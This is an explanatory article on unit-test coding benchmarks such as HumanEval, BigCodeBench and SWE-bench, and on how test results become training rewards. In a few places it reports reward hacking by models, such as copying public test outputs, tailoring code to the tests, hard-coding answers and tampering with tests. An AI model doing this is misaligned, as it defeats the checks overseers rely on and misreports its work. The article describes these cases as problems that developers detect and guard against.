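# Unit-test coding benchmarks such as HumanEval and BigCodeBench as stand-ins for human judgement of code

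## What HumanEval, BigCodeBench and their successors measure

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks used to score the code a language model (a system trained to continue text, including code) writes. An execution-based benchmark scores that code by running it. Each task comes with unit tests, small programs that run the code on a given input and check the result, and the model gets credit only if its code passes. HumanEval, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known early example. SWE-bench applied the same kind of check to bug reports from real software projects in 2023, and BigCodeBench followed in 2024 with tasks that depend on outside software libraries.

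No person reads the code during scoring. People still use the results to answer questions they could have asked a developer, such as which of two models writes better code or whether a particular answer is any good. In this field, a human preference is a person's choice between two answers to the same request. Some websites collect these choices from visitors who see the answers side by side, but this takes people and time. A test result is a proxy, meaning a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, and it takes very little time or labour to obtain.

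Tests are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward signal, and the training process adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The score can come directly from tests or from a reward model, which developers train or prompt to score answers as people would. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, developers usually use test cases and simple rules for tasks that a program can check, and have traditionally used a reward model built on extensive human annotation for everything else.

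Using test results as a stand-in for human judgement of code involves two approximations. The first is treating code that passes the tests as functionally correct. Functionally correct code does what the task asks on every valid input, but tests check only the inputs they contain. Researchers often acknowledge this approximation. For example, *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) takes the test suites of HumanEval and BigCodeBench "as a proxy for correctness". The second is using correctness as a proxy for what a person would choose. How accurate each approximation is depends a good deal on the tasks and tests.

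### One HumanEval task, from prompt to verdict

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, together with Codex, a family of GPT models they had trained further on public code from GitHub. The benchmark has 164 Python problems covering language comprehension, algorithms and simple mathematics. Some resemble easy job-interview questions.

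In one published HumanEval example, the model receives a function's signature, `def solution(lst):`, which sets the function's name and input. Below it is a docstring, a plain-English description that asks for the sum of all the odd elements in even positions of a non-empty list of integers. The docstring also gives three worked examples, including one where the list [5, 8, 7, 1] should yield 12. The model continues the text from there, and the evaluation software cuts it off once it begins something new, such as another function.

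The successful Codex answer is a single line that adds up the odd values at even positions in the list. Python counts positions from zero, so in [5, 8, 7, 1] the even positions hold 5 and 7, which add up to 12. If a program counted from one, the even positions would hold 8 and 1, and it would wrongly return 1 because only the 1 is odd, even though its code would look quite plausible.

The evaluation software runs the function against tests that the model has not seen, on average 7.7 per problem. A solution counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026), so a function that fails one test scores the same as one that crashes on the first line. Evaluators usually also set a time limit to deal with programs that never finish; in *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) it is three seconds. Nothing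 else about the code affects the result, including its variable names, comments, length, layout and speed within the time limit.

The generated programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot alter the host machine or reach the network. Chen and colleagues used one because model-written code is often wrong and may be harmful, and because GitHub, the source of the training data, is known to contain malicious programs.

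The tasks are small but vary a lot in difficulty. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, passed in 90% of attempts when the task was to add one to each element of a list, about 17% on the odd-elements task, and 0.5% when it had to undo a scrambling of a string's letters.

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because their models had trained on a large fraction of GitHub, which already holds solutions to problems from many public sources. For instance, more than ten repositories contained solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. A model could score well on such problems by reproducing solutions from its training data.

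The more consequential choice in HumanEval was to run the generated code. Until then researchers had mostly scored such code by comparing it with a reference solution, either exactly or with a measure such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts overlapping runs of words. These comparisons are unreliable because a task has a huge number of correct programs, most of which look little like the reference, and a wrong program can differ from it by one character. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's correct and incorrect answers to the same problems and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily, with wrong programs often scoring higher than right ones.

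They thought perhaps their most convincing argument was that human developers also judge code by functional correctness. In test-driven development, programmers turn the requirements into tests before writing any code, and success means passing them. Few organisations go that far, but most make new code pass unit tests before they merge it into a product. The case for HumanEval therefore rested from the start on a claim about how people judge code, though passing the tests is usually only one of the conditions people set for accepting it.

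### Counting successes with pass@k

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual score, pass@k, is therefore the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes all of a task's tests, averaged over the tasks.

The obvious way to measure it is to draw k answers per task and see whether any passes, but the result jumps around from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n of answers for each task (200 in their experiments), count the number c that pass, and compute

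pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The formula is easier to read from the inside out. Suppose someone picks k of the n answers at random. There are C(n, k) possible picks. A pick misses every correct answer only if it comes entirely from the n − c wrong ones, and there are C(n − c, k) picks like that. The fraction is thus the chance of finding nothing that works, and one minus the fraction is the chance of finding at least one answer that does. If there are fewer than k wrong answers, every pick must include a right one and the value is 1.

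If three of ten samples pass, n = 10 and c = 3. For k = 1 the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, the share of correct answers. For k = 5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them include no correct answer, so pass@5 = 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Treating the five attempts as independent, each with a 0.30 chance of passing, gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its results are too low on average because the 0.30 is itself an estimate, and errors in it do not cancel out when 0.7 is raised to the fifth power.

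The choice of k changes what a pass@k score measures. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that the Italian open model EngGPT2-MoE-16B scores 45.2% at pass@1 and 92.0% at pass@8 on HumanEval. The first figure is the success rate a user gets from a single request, whereas reaching the second would require eight answers and a perfect way of picking among them.

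The perfect way to choose among a model's answers is to run the tests, but most users don't have them. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, where someone types a prompt, no unit tests exist, and the tool should show one suggestion. They measured the difference on Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on correct standalone functions. A single answer solved 37.7% of the problems. Drawing 100 answers and keeping the one with the highest average probability under the model solved 44.5%, while using the tests to choose among 100 solved 77.5%. Pass@1 is the natural figure to compare with human preferences, since a person comparing two models normally sees one answer from each.

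### BigCodeBench

HumanEval's problems can be solved with only the docstring and the basic language. Much everyday programming consists of calling code that other people have written, and BigCodeBench tests this. It has 1,140 Python tasks that span 723 function calls from 139 libraries, according to *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025). The tasks fall into seven domains: computation, visualisation, general utilities, time, system operations, networking and cryptography. The libraries include numpy and pandas, the standard Python tools for numerical work and for tables of data. An average task involves 2.8 libraries, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), so a typical answer has to combine several.

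Each task still asks for one function. It specifies the function's expected behaviour, its inputs and outputs, the libraries it needs and sometimes the errors it should raise. Each task comes with a reference solution and a test suite. *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2025), a survey, reports that GPT-4 and 20 human experts produced the tasks together and refined them with test cases in a sandbox. Other language models then attempted the tasks, and seven experts cross-checked them. Human performance averaged 97%.

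BigCodeBench has an average of 5.6 tests per task, fewer than HumanEval, with branch coverage of about 99%. Branch coverage is the share of the possible paths at decision points, such as an "if", that the tests run at least once. High coverage means that the tests run almost all of the measured code, but it is weaker evidence of how many different wrong programs they would catch.

Every BigCodeBench task has two wordings. The Complete version is a long structured docstring like HumanEval's, with parameter types, usage examples and notes. The Instruct version condenses this into a shorter, human-like request, according to *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025). The official BigCodeBench leaderboard labels the Instruct version a "Vibe Check" and presents it as a test of whether models understand what people intend. Models scored 8.5% lower on average on the Instruct version, a result that *Introspective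 Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) cites from the benchmark's creators. The Instruct version is closer to what a person types into a chat window, but unit tests still grade the answers to both.

The leaderboard also has a Hard set of 148 tasks. Each needs more than two libraries, has a solution longer than the average of 426 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and was solved in fewer than half of the evaluated models' attempts. Rankings on both sets use pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. This removes randomness, so each task gets one answer and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

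### SWE-bench

In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to whole software projects instead of single functions. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. They kept those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue such as a bug or feature request, changed the project's tests, and made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the full codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The patch succeeds if it applies cleanly and passes both the tests that the original fix turned from fail to pass and a further set, with a median of 51, that check whether the rest of the project still works. The best model at launch, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the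 issues. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes later extensions of the format to other programming languages, issues that include images, and longer tasks. One widely used descendant is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human annotators screened for unclear issues and unfair tests.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval's tasks with one attempt per task, while GPT-3 solved none. By late 2025 the best scores were above 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). In the review *Vibe Coding* (August 2026), Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues also put leading models at or above 95% and attribute most of the remaining errors to faults in the dataset.

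*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably tell the top models apart and are near the highest level observed. It found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it studied, and names HumanEval as an example. A model that scores 95% on HumanEval fails about eight of the 164 tasks. The standard error of that score, the typical size of the chance variation in it, is about 1.7 points, so two models near that level need to differ by four or five points before the gap clearly exceeds noise, or somewhat less if they are compared task by task. Only five points remain above 95%, so HumanEval no longer separates the leading models, and any ordering of them by HumanEval score is largely chance. Such an ordering could not follow developers' preferences closely even if every test were perfect.

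HumanEval can still distinguish weaker models, even though the strongest ones score near the maximum. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on HumanEval+, a version with many more tests per problem. The same four scored between 6.5% and 23.8% on BigCodeBench. Two of them, DeepSeek-Coder and QwenCoder, were nearly level on HumanEval+, at 70.1% and 71.3%, but scored 20.6% and 8.2% on BigCodeBench.

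It is less clear whether BigCodeBench is saturated at the frontier. Michels and colleagues put leading models at around 60%, far below the human 97%, and conclude that the benchmark is nowhere near saturated. But DeepSeek's newest base model, which has not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, already reaches 60.6%. Either the 60% describes models that are no longer leading, or something besides ability is holding the scores down. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" for top models that cluster well below the ceiling, and they list defects in the benchmark among the possible causes. *PreMaQ* (2026) may have found such defects, since it dropped 42 BigCodeBench tasks because the supplied reference solutions failed the supplied tests on the researchers' machines.

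Published BigCodeBench scores leave room for improvement, but it remains unclear whether the benchmark would reliably rank today's leading models. Current scores for finished models would settle this, but they are hard to find. *DeepSeek-V4* reports HumanEval and BigCodeBench scores only for base models. It compares its finished model with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on other tests, including SWE-bench Verified and competition problems.

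The table combines the base-model figures from *DeepSeek-V4* and its successor's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The two models that appear in both reports have the same scores in each.

| Base model | HumanEval, pass@1 (%) | BigCodeBench, pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.8 | 63.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.5 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 79.4 | 60.6 |

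The three newer models rank in the same order on both benchmarks, but the oldest comes last on HumanEval, 14 points behind V4-Pro, and first on BigCodeBench, almost 5 points ahead of it. Four models from one company are a small sample, and the prompts differed, with three worked examples in the BigCodeBench runs and none in the HumanEval runs. Still, both scores are pass rates on unit tests for short Python functions. Rankings this different cannot both match developers' preferences, so it matters which benchmark someone picks as the stand-in.

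In under three years, SWE-bench has become saturated like HumanEval. Claude Fable 5 reached 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026, and *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found the top five models on SWE-bench within 1.3 points of one another. SWE-Bench Pro, Scale AI's harder successor, is nearly saturated too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or discarded about two thirds of the original tasks, and eleven systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4% on the revised set of 642. The paper also introduced a Hard split to keep scores further apart, and the same systems range from 52.9% to 98.0% on it. The split has 51 tasks, so each is worth about two percentage points.

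## Why test results are used in place of judgement, and how they become a reward

Besides ranking models on leaderboards, developers use tests to label single answers as good or bad, for instance when they sample many answers and keep one that passes. They also use tests to reward a model in training, where each result affects what the model will write next. Tests that are accurate enough for a leaderboard may be too inaccurate for labelling or training, because errors that cancel out in an average still leave individual results wrong.

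### Ranking models correctly while mislabelling their answers

Suppose models A and B each answer 100 requests, and a developer would accept 70 of A's answers and 50 of B's. Suppose also that, for both models, 80% of the acceptable answers and 30% of the unacceptable ones pass the tests.

| | Acceptable, passes | Unacceptable, passes | Total passing | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 56 | 9 | 65 | 23 |
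| Model B | 40 | 15 | 55 | 25 |

The tests rank A above B, as the developer would, but 48 of the 200 test verdicts are wrong. The developer would reject 24 of the 120 passing answers (20%) and accept 24 of the 80 failing answers (30%).

The ranking is correct because acceptable answers are more likely to pass than unacceptable ones. Let q be the share of a model's answers that people would accept, s the chance that an acceptable answer passes, and f the chance that an unacceptable one does. The expected pass rate is then f + (s − f)q, which rises with q whenever s is greater than f. Poor tests shrink the gap between the models (here from 20 points to 10) but don't reverse it, so with enough tasks the better model still scores higher.

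This only works if s and f are about the same for both models. If B's unacceptable answers passed 60% of the time instead of 30%, B would pass 70 tasks and overtake A. That could happen if the tests rarely checked for the kinds of mistakes B makes, or if B's developers had trained it on similar tests.

Tests also can't distinguish between the answers in many of the comparisons people make. If two models each pass 95% of tasks and their failures are independent, both pass on about 90% of tasks. The tests score those pairs of answers equally, though a developer may well prefer one of the two.

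### The argument in four premises

The argument for letting a test result replace a developer's opinion has four premises:

1. Tests detect correctness. Code that passes does what the task asks, and code that fails does not.
2. Correctness is most of what people want. Given two answers, a developer usually picks the one that works.
3. Benchmark tasks resemble real tasks. A model that does well on the benchmark also does well on what developers ask of it.
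4. The link survives optimisation. Test results still track preferences after someone has used them to select or train models.

How far the premises must hold depends on how the test results are used, and none has to hold without exception. For a leaderboard, it is enough that test results and human preferences agree on average, and about equally well for every model listed. Someone labelling a single answer needs the tests to be right about that answer, but may not care whether benchmark tasks are realistic, since they may be using their own request and tests. Training depends on all four premises. It makes the model more likely to produce whatever scores well, so any kind of unacceptable answer that reliably passes the tests will tend to become more common.

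### What speaks for the tests

Chen and colleagues argued for HumanEval on the grounds that developers rely on tests themselves. They also took training problems from programming-contest and interview-preparation sites, which automatically check people's submissions against hidden unit tests. These practices are good evidence that people require code to work, but weaker evidence that they want little else from it.

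Another argument is that people are poor judges of code they have not run. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, cite studies going back to 1990 in which people who only read code often misjudged whether it was correct. Their website, BigCodeArena, shows visitors answers from two anonymous models, runs the code, and lets visitors try the results before voting. In one example, both models wrote plausible code for a photo-gallery website, and it was hard to tell which was better from the code alone, but one was clearly better once the pages ran.

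This is a strong argument for running code before judging it, but a weaker one for doing without a human judge. The winning gallery had a working, attractive grid of high-resolution pictures. A unit test can check that the pictures load, but it normally wouldn't check whether the page looks good.

In practice, tests are probably used mainly because human judgements take too long to collect. BigCodeArena collected about 14,000 conversations in five months, of which 4,731 yielded votes that met the researchers' quality rules. Each training run in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires scores for 786,432 answers (768 updates, each with 64 problems and 16 answers per problem). Collecting that many votes at BigCodeArena's pace would take nearly 70 years. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) accordingly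 recommends basing the reward on execution whenever tests or a compiler are available.

Tests should also be repeatable, giving the same program the same verdict every time, but in practice errors in the surrounding software can change the verdict. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model for autonomous coding, describes training runs that crashed or improved very slowly. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that about 16% of attempts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox instead of the model. One group of bugs made the checking software read the wrong system settings, which gave 6–7% of samples the wrong verdict. Fixing these bugs reduced the share to below 1%.

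Some tasks are faulty before any model attempts them. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), a report on a production coding agent, describes a check of 14,601 training environments that found 6.9% invalid. Most of those failed the checks on their starting state. If developers leave such tasks in, the model can score zero whatever it writes.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that execution-based benchmarks such as HumanEval and BigCodeBench "may be able to serve as a proxy for coding reward" but do not cover the range of real-world scenarios. Terry Yue Zhuo, the paper's first author, also led the work on BigCodeBench. The group built a separate benchmark, BigCodeReward, to measure how well reward models match people's votes.

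### From a test run to a training update

The simplest way to turn tests into a reward is all or nothing. If a task has K tests, let s_k(y) be 1 when answer y passes test k and 0 when it fails. The pass rate of the answer is

r(y) = (s_1(y) + … + s_K(y)) / K

and the binary reward is 1 if r(y) = 1 and 0 otherwise. This is the rule HumanEval uses for scoring, applied to every answer the model produces in training.

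The training algorithm then has to decide how far to raise or lower the probability of each answer. A common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares answers to the same task with one another. The model writes a group of answers, the tests give each a reward R_i, and the algorithm computes an advantage

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, roughly in proportion to its size.

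Suppose the model writes eight answers and three of them pass. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each failing answer gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, or about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

If only one of the eight answers passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65. This helps when the model has just found its first solution to a hard problem. But if that answer is a false pass, meaning a wrong answer that the tests accept, training reinforces it about twice as strongly as it would if three answers had passed. The false pass also lowers the advantages of the other seven, including any that came close to a real solution.

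If all eight answers pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. This is the main weakness of the binary reward, since on difficult problems a whole group often fails. Developers have tried to address this by giving failing answers some credit.

### Partial credit

*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an early version from Salesforce Research, gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed when run, −0.3 if it ran but failed any test, and +1.0 if it passed them all. It also trained a second network, a critic, to predict which of these four outcomes a program would have. The critic's internal states gave the model an estimate for each token instead of only a single number for the whole program. With one attempt per problem, the best models trained this way solved just over 2% of APPS, a difficult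 set of programming problems.

CodeRL's scale separates kinds of failure, but a program that fails one test of ten gets the same −0.3 as one that fails all ten. Using the pass rate r(y) as the reward makes finer distinctions, so a program that passes nine tests of ten gets 0.9. The reward then varies within most groups, even when no answer in the group is fully correct.

But a wrong answer can now earn nearly as much reward as a right one. If the earlier group of eight answers is scored on ten tests, for example, three answers might pass all ten, one wrong answer might pass nine, and the other four might pass two each.

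| Answers | Tests passed | Advantage with binary reward | Advantage with pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct | 10 of 10 | +1.29 | +1.06 |
| One wrong | 9 of 10 | −0.77 | +0.80 |
| Four wrong | 2 of 10 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

Training makes the nearly passing answer less likely with the binary reward but more likely with the pass-rate reward, which reinforces it about three quarters as strongly as a correct answer. Reinforcing it may be useful if it has one small bug, because similar answers might include the fixed version, but is harmful if its approach can never work.

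Li and colleagues give an example of the harmful kind. The task was to compute, for each cell in a grid of integers, the product of all the other cells, modulo 12,345. One answer relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. It received a higher advantage than another answer that passed fewer tests but was closer to a workable solution.

To find out how much this matters, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each reward and kept everything else the same. The training set had 3,521 problems from two collections, LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, and the test set had 403 others. They trained all three models with GRPO. They also trained the DeepSeek model with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other answers in the group and does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows results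 averaged over the two collections.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, binary (%) | Pass@1, pass-rate (%) | Pass@16, binary (%) | Pass@16, pass-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

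Three of the four differences at pass@1 are 0.3 points or less, too small to be meaningful. At pass@16, the binary reward is ahead in every comparison, by about two points. In the main experiment, which used the DeepSeek model and GRPO, the pass-rate reward improved the model faster at first, but the advantage faded. The two finished models had the same result, solved or failed, on 97% of the training tasks. Two variants did no better at pass@1. Giving harder tests more weight reached 40.4%, and starting with the pass-rate reward before switching to the binary one reached 40.6%.

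Partial credit gave the models plenty of extra feedback, so Li and colleagues tested whether that feedback moved a model towards correct solutions. They took 392 tasks on which none of the model's 16 answers passed every test, and got a fully passing answer to each task from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. A single update with pass rate as the reward made those passing answers barely more likely. Some of the model's own 16 answers moved it towards the solution and others moved it away, so much of the effect cancelled out.

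DeepSeek-R1 also sorted the failed answers into near misses and answers with a deeper fault, such as the wrong algorithm or code tailored to the tests. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both kinds, the best-scoring answer with a deeper fault passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. These labels are one model's opinion, but the measurement of the updates does not depend on them. The APPS paper had reported the percentage of tests passed, to get steadier numbers from weak models. In 2021, Chen and colleagues rejected that percentage as a benchmark score and counted only answers that passed every test.

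Partial credit may still be workable. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found in *Beyond Binary* that a plain pass-rate reward can do worse than a binary one, which they attribute to the number of easy tests. For just over half of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests were easy enough that an untrained Qwen3-8B passed them over 80% of the time. A model can therefore raise its score more easily by passing a few more easy tests than by solving the hard case that matters.

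Their method gives each test a weight

w_j = exp(−α ρ_j) / (N(ρ_j) + δ)

where ρ_j is the share of the model's current answers that pass test j, N(ρ_j) estimates how many tests have a similar pass rate, α sets how strongly to favour hard tests, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. A test counts for more if few answers pass it and few other tests are like it. The method also keeps a separate binary reward for passing the whole suite. Wang and colleagues report gains of up to 8.83 points at pass@1 over other methods.

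This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' experiments, in which reweighting failed. Li and colleagues sorted the tests into easy, medium and hard in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues recompute the weights as the model improves. The two studies also used different training problems. Both groups agree that the raw pass rate is a poor measure of how close an answer is to being right.

### Test results as preference pairs

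Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. People often choose the preferred answer in ordinary chat training, but for code, test results can determine which answer is preferred.

Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, collected problems and tests from sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The researchers then picked one passing answer at random as "chosen" and one failing answer as "rejected", which gave them about 3,000 pairs. Training minimises this loss, summed over the pairs:

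−log S( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the passing answer and y⁻ the failing one, π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. The loss falls when training makes the passing answer more likely, relative to the failing one, than it was at the start.

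CodeQwen1.5 7B improved from 82.9% to 87.8% on HumanEval, and two other models of similar size gained about two and four points. Training on the passing answers alone did not raise any of the three models' HumanEval scores, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the failing answers.

The results also depended on which model wrote the answers in the pairs. When DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B was trained on pairs written by CodeQwen1.5, it did slightly worse on three of the four benchmarks than it had before this training. Miao and colleagues recommend generating the pairs with the model that will learn from them.

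The word "preference" can mislead here, because unit tests choose between the programs, not people. An ugly program that passes is chosen over a clear, well-designed one with a single bug. The evaluation has the same limitation, because HumanEval also uses unit tests. A higher score shows that the model passes more tests, but not that people like its code better.

### Feedback over several attempts

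Programmers rarely get everything right the first time, so they run the code, read the errors and try again. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to do the same, using competitive programming problems from the CodeContests collection.

The model writes a program, and the software runs it on a set of public tests. If any fail, the software adds the errors and results to the conversation and the model tries again, up to three attempts in all. Once the program passes the public tests or the attempts run out, the model gets a reward of +1 if its final program passes every public test and every test in a private set, and −1 if it fails any. Each response without valid code lowers the reward by 0.2. The full reward also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

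Private tests are needed because the public ones reveal their expected outputs. A model could copy those outputs into its next program and pass the public tests without solving the problem. Copying them won't pass the private tests, as long as those stay hidden.

With up to three attempts per problem, Llama 3.1 70B went from solving 27.5% of the test problems to 40.1%, and the 8B version went from 10.5% to 16.0%. To check whether the models were using the feedback, Gehring and colleagues replaced it with results from a faulty program for an unrelated problem. The models became much worse at repairing their errors. The smaller model's success with independent single attempts fell from 11.8% to 9.7%, so it had mainly gained skill at repair.

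RLEF is closer to how developers work than a single attempt is, and users may value a model that responds well to error messages. But the final reward still depends only on the tests and on whether the code is valid, so a program that gets messier with each repair gets the same +1 as a tidy one if both pass the tests.

### Raw test results or a learned reward

Developers can also train a reward model on test outcomes and use its scores in place of the outcomes themselves. DeepSeek did this in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), even though it had test cases for every coding prompt in its reinforcement learning data. Some prompts had only a few tests, which did not cover everything the code should do, and the team reasoned that a 0-or-1 reward from such tests could be noisy.

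They then compared training with the reward model to training with the raw test results on two in-house problem sets, Leetcode and Leetcode-zh. The reward model clearly did better, so they used it in all later experiments.

A reward model trained on imperfect test results could outperform them, plausibly because it learns from many problems at once. A wrong answer that passes three weak tests may closely resemble answers that failed thorough tests on other problems, so the reward model can score it low. The model also gives scores between 0 and 1, while the tests give only 0 or 1.

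Zhu and colleagues describe the training as aligning the model with human preferences, but their preference data for code came from compiler feedback and test cases. The reward model could therefore correct some of the tests' errors about whether code works, but it had no direct way to learn that people prefer clear names or short functions, because its labels didn't depend on either.

Wang and colleagues note that a learned reward also needs extra computing and that a model may learn to exploit the reward's errors. Other developers still use raw test results as the reward. *CodeMidas* (2026), for instance, describes GRPO training on the outcomes of automatically written tests, with no reward model. DeepSeek's comparison is good evidence that a learned reward can help when tests are limited, but it covers only one company's model and two private problem sets.

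### How current models combine tests and judges

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) calls unit tests "a reliable and scalable learning signal". Qwen's developers use them well beyond contest problems, for tasks that use libraries, handle data formats or require secure code. Qwen's own models, rather than people, wrote several candidate tests for each task, and the developers kept the ones that agreed best with a majority of independently generated solutions. Producing tests this way takes even less human work, but if most of the solutions share a misreading of the task, the developers can end up keeping a test that contains the same mistake.

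Qwen's developers opened each generated web page in a browser instead of relying on unit tests. A model that can read images checked screenshots for layout, completeness and visual quality, and compared screenshots taken before and after simulated clicks. Pages that failed these checks did not enter the training data. For general answers, another model compared responses in pairs on accuracy, usefulness and conversational style.

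The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a reward with several parts. The largest is all or nothing, and the model gets it only if the tests for the bug now pass and the tests for existing behaviour still do. The model is penalised for things like repeated text and malformed tool calls. A failed attempt can still earn partial credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests. Li and colleagues found no lasting gain from this kind of credit, but they trained without a critic and KAT-Coder's training uses one, so their result may not carry over.

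The KwaiKAT Team also writes that passing tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for good training data. Some successful attempts contained hard-coded answers or had tampered with the tests, and the team removed these or gave them less weight. During reinforcement learning, a separate judge model assesses the whole attempt, including whether the agent reproduced the bug before changing the code and ran suitable tests afterwards. The team trained this judge on attempts in which people had marked and explained the faults. Some human judgement therefore remains in the reward, though the test score carries the most weight.

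## How closely benchmark rankings follow developers' preferences

Ranking models is the least demanding use of test results, since errors on single answers can average out. It is also the easiest to check, because researchers can compare a ranking by pass rate with a ranking of the same models by developers' votes. Copilot Arena and BigCodeArena both make this comparison for BigCodeBench. In Copilot Arena, programmers chose between completions inside their own editor, and in BigCodeArena, people ran both programs before voting. BigCodeBench's ranking showed almost no agreement with Copilot Arena's and agreed moderately with BigCodeArena's, but both studies had too few models to measure agreement precisely. Another study, RealHumanEval, timed people while they worked with different models, and its results cast some doubt on whether preferences are the right standard for judging the tests.

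### From votes to a ranking

A single vote records that one person preferred one model's answer on one request. To turn thousands of votes into a ranking, both studies fit a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model i a strength β_i and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

p_ij = e^(β_i) / (e^(β_i) + e^(β_j))

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their strengths. Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a gap of 1 gives the stronger one about 73% of the votes. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Because every vote helps place both models relative to all the others, the method can rank two models that rarely met. It assumes that a single scale is enough, so no set of strengths could reproduce the results if voters preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

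Both studies compare the resulting order with other leaderboards by Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Since the formula squares the differences, one model that sits near the top of one list and near the bottom of the other can pull the result down a long way.

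### Copilot Arena: votes inside the editor

*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. When a programmer pauses, the extension fetches a completion from each of two models and, once both are ready, shows them one above the other in random order. The programmer can accept the top one with Tab, accept the bottom one with Shift+Tab, or reject both by continuing to type. Each acceptance counts as a vote for the model that wrote the completion. The extension reveals the models' names only after the choice.

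Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, an average of about seven votes per user. By April 2025, Chi and colleagues had counted more than 25,000 votes but still reported the same correlations.

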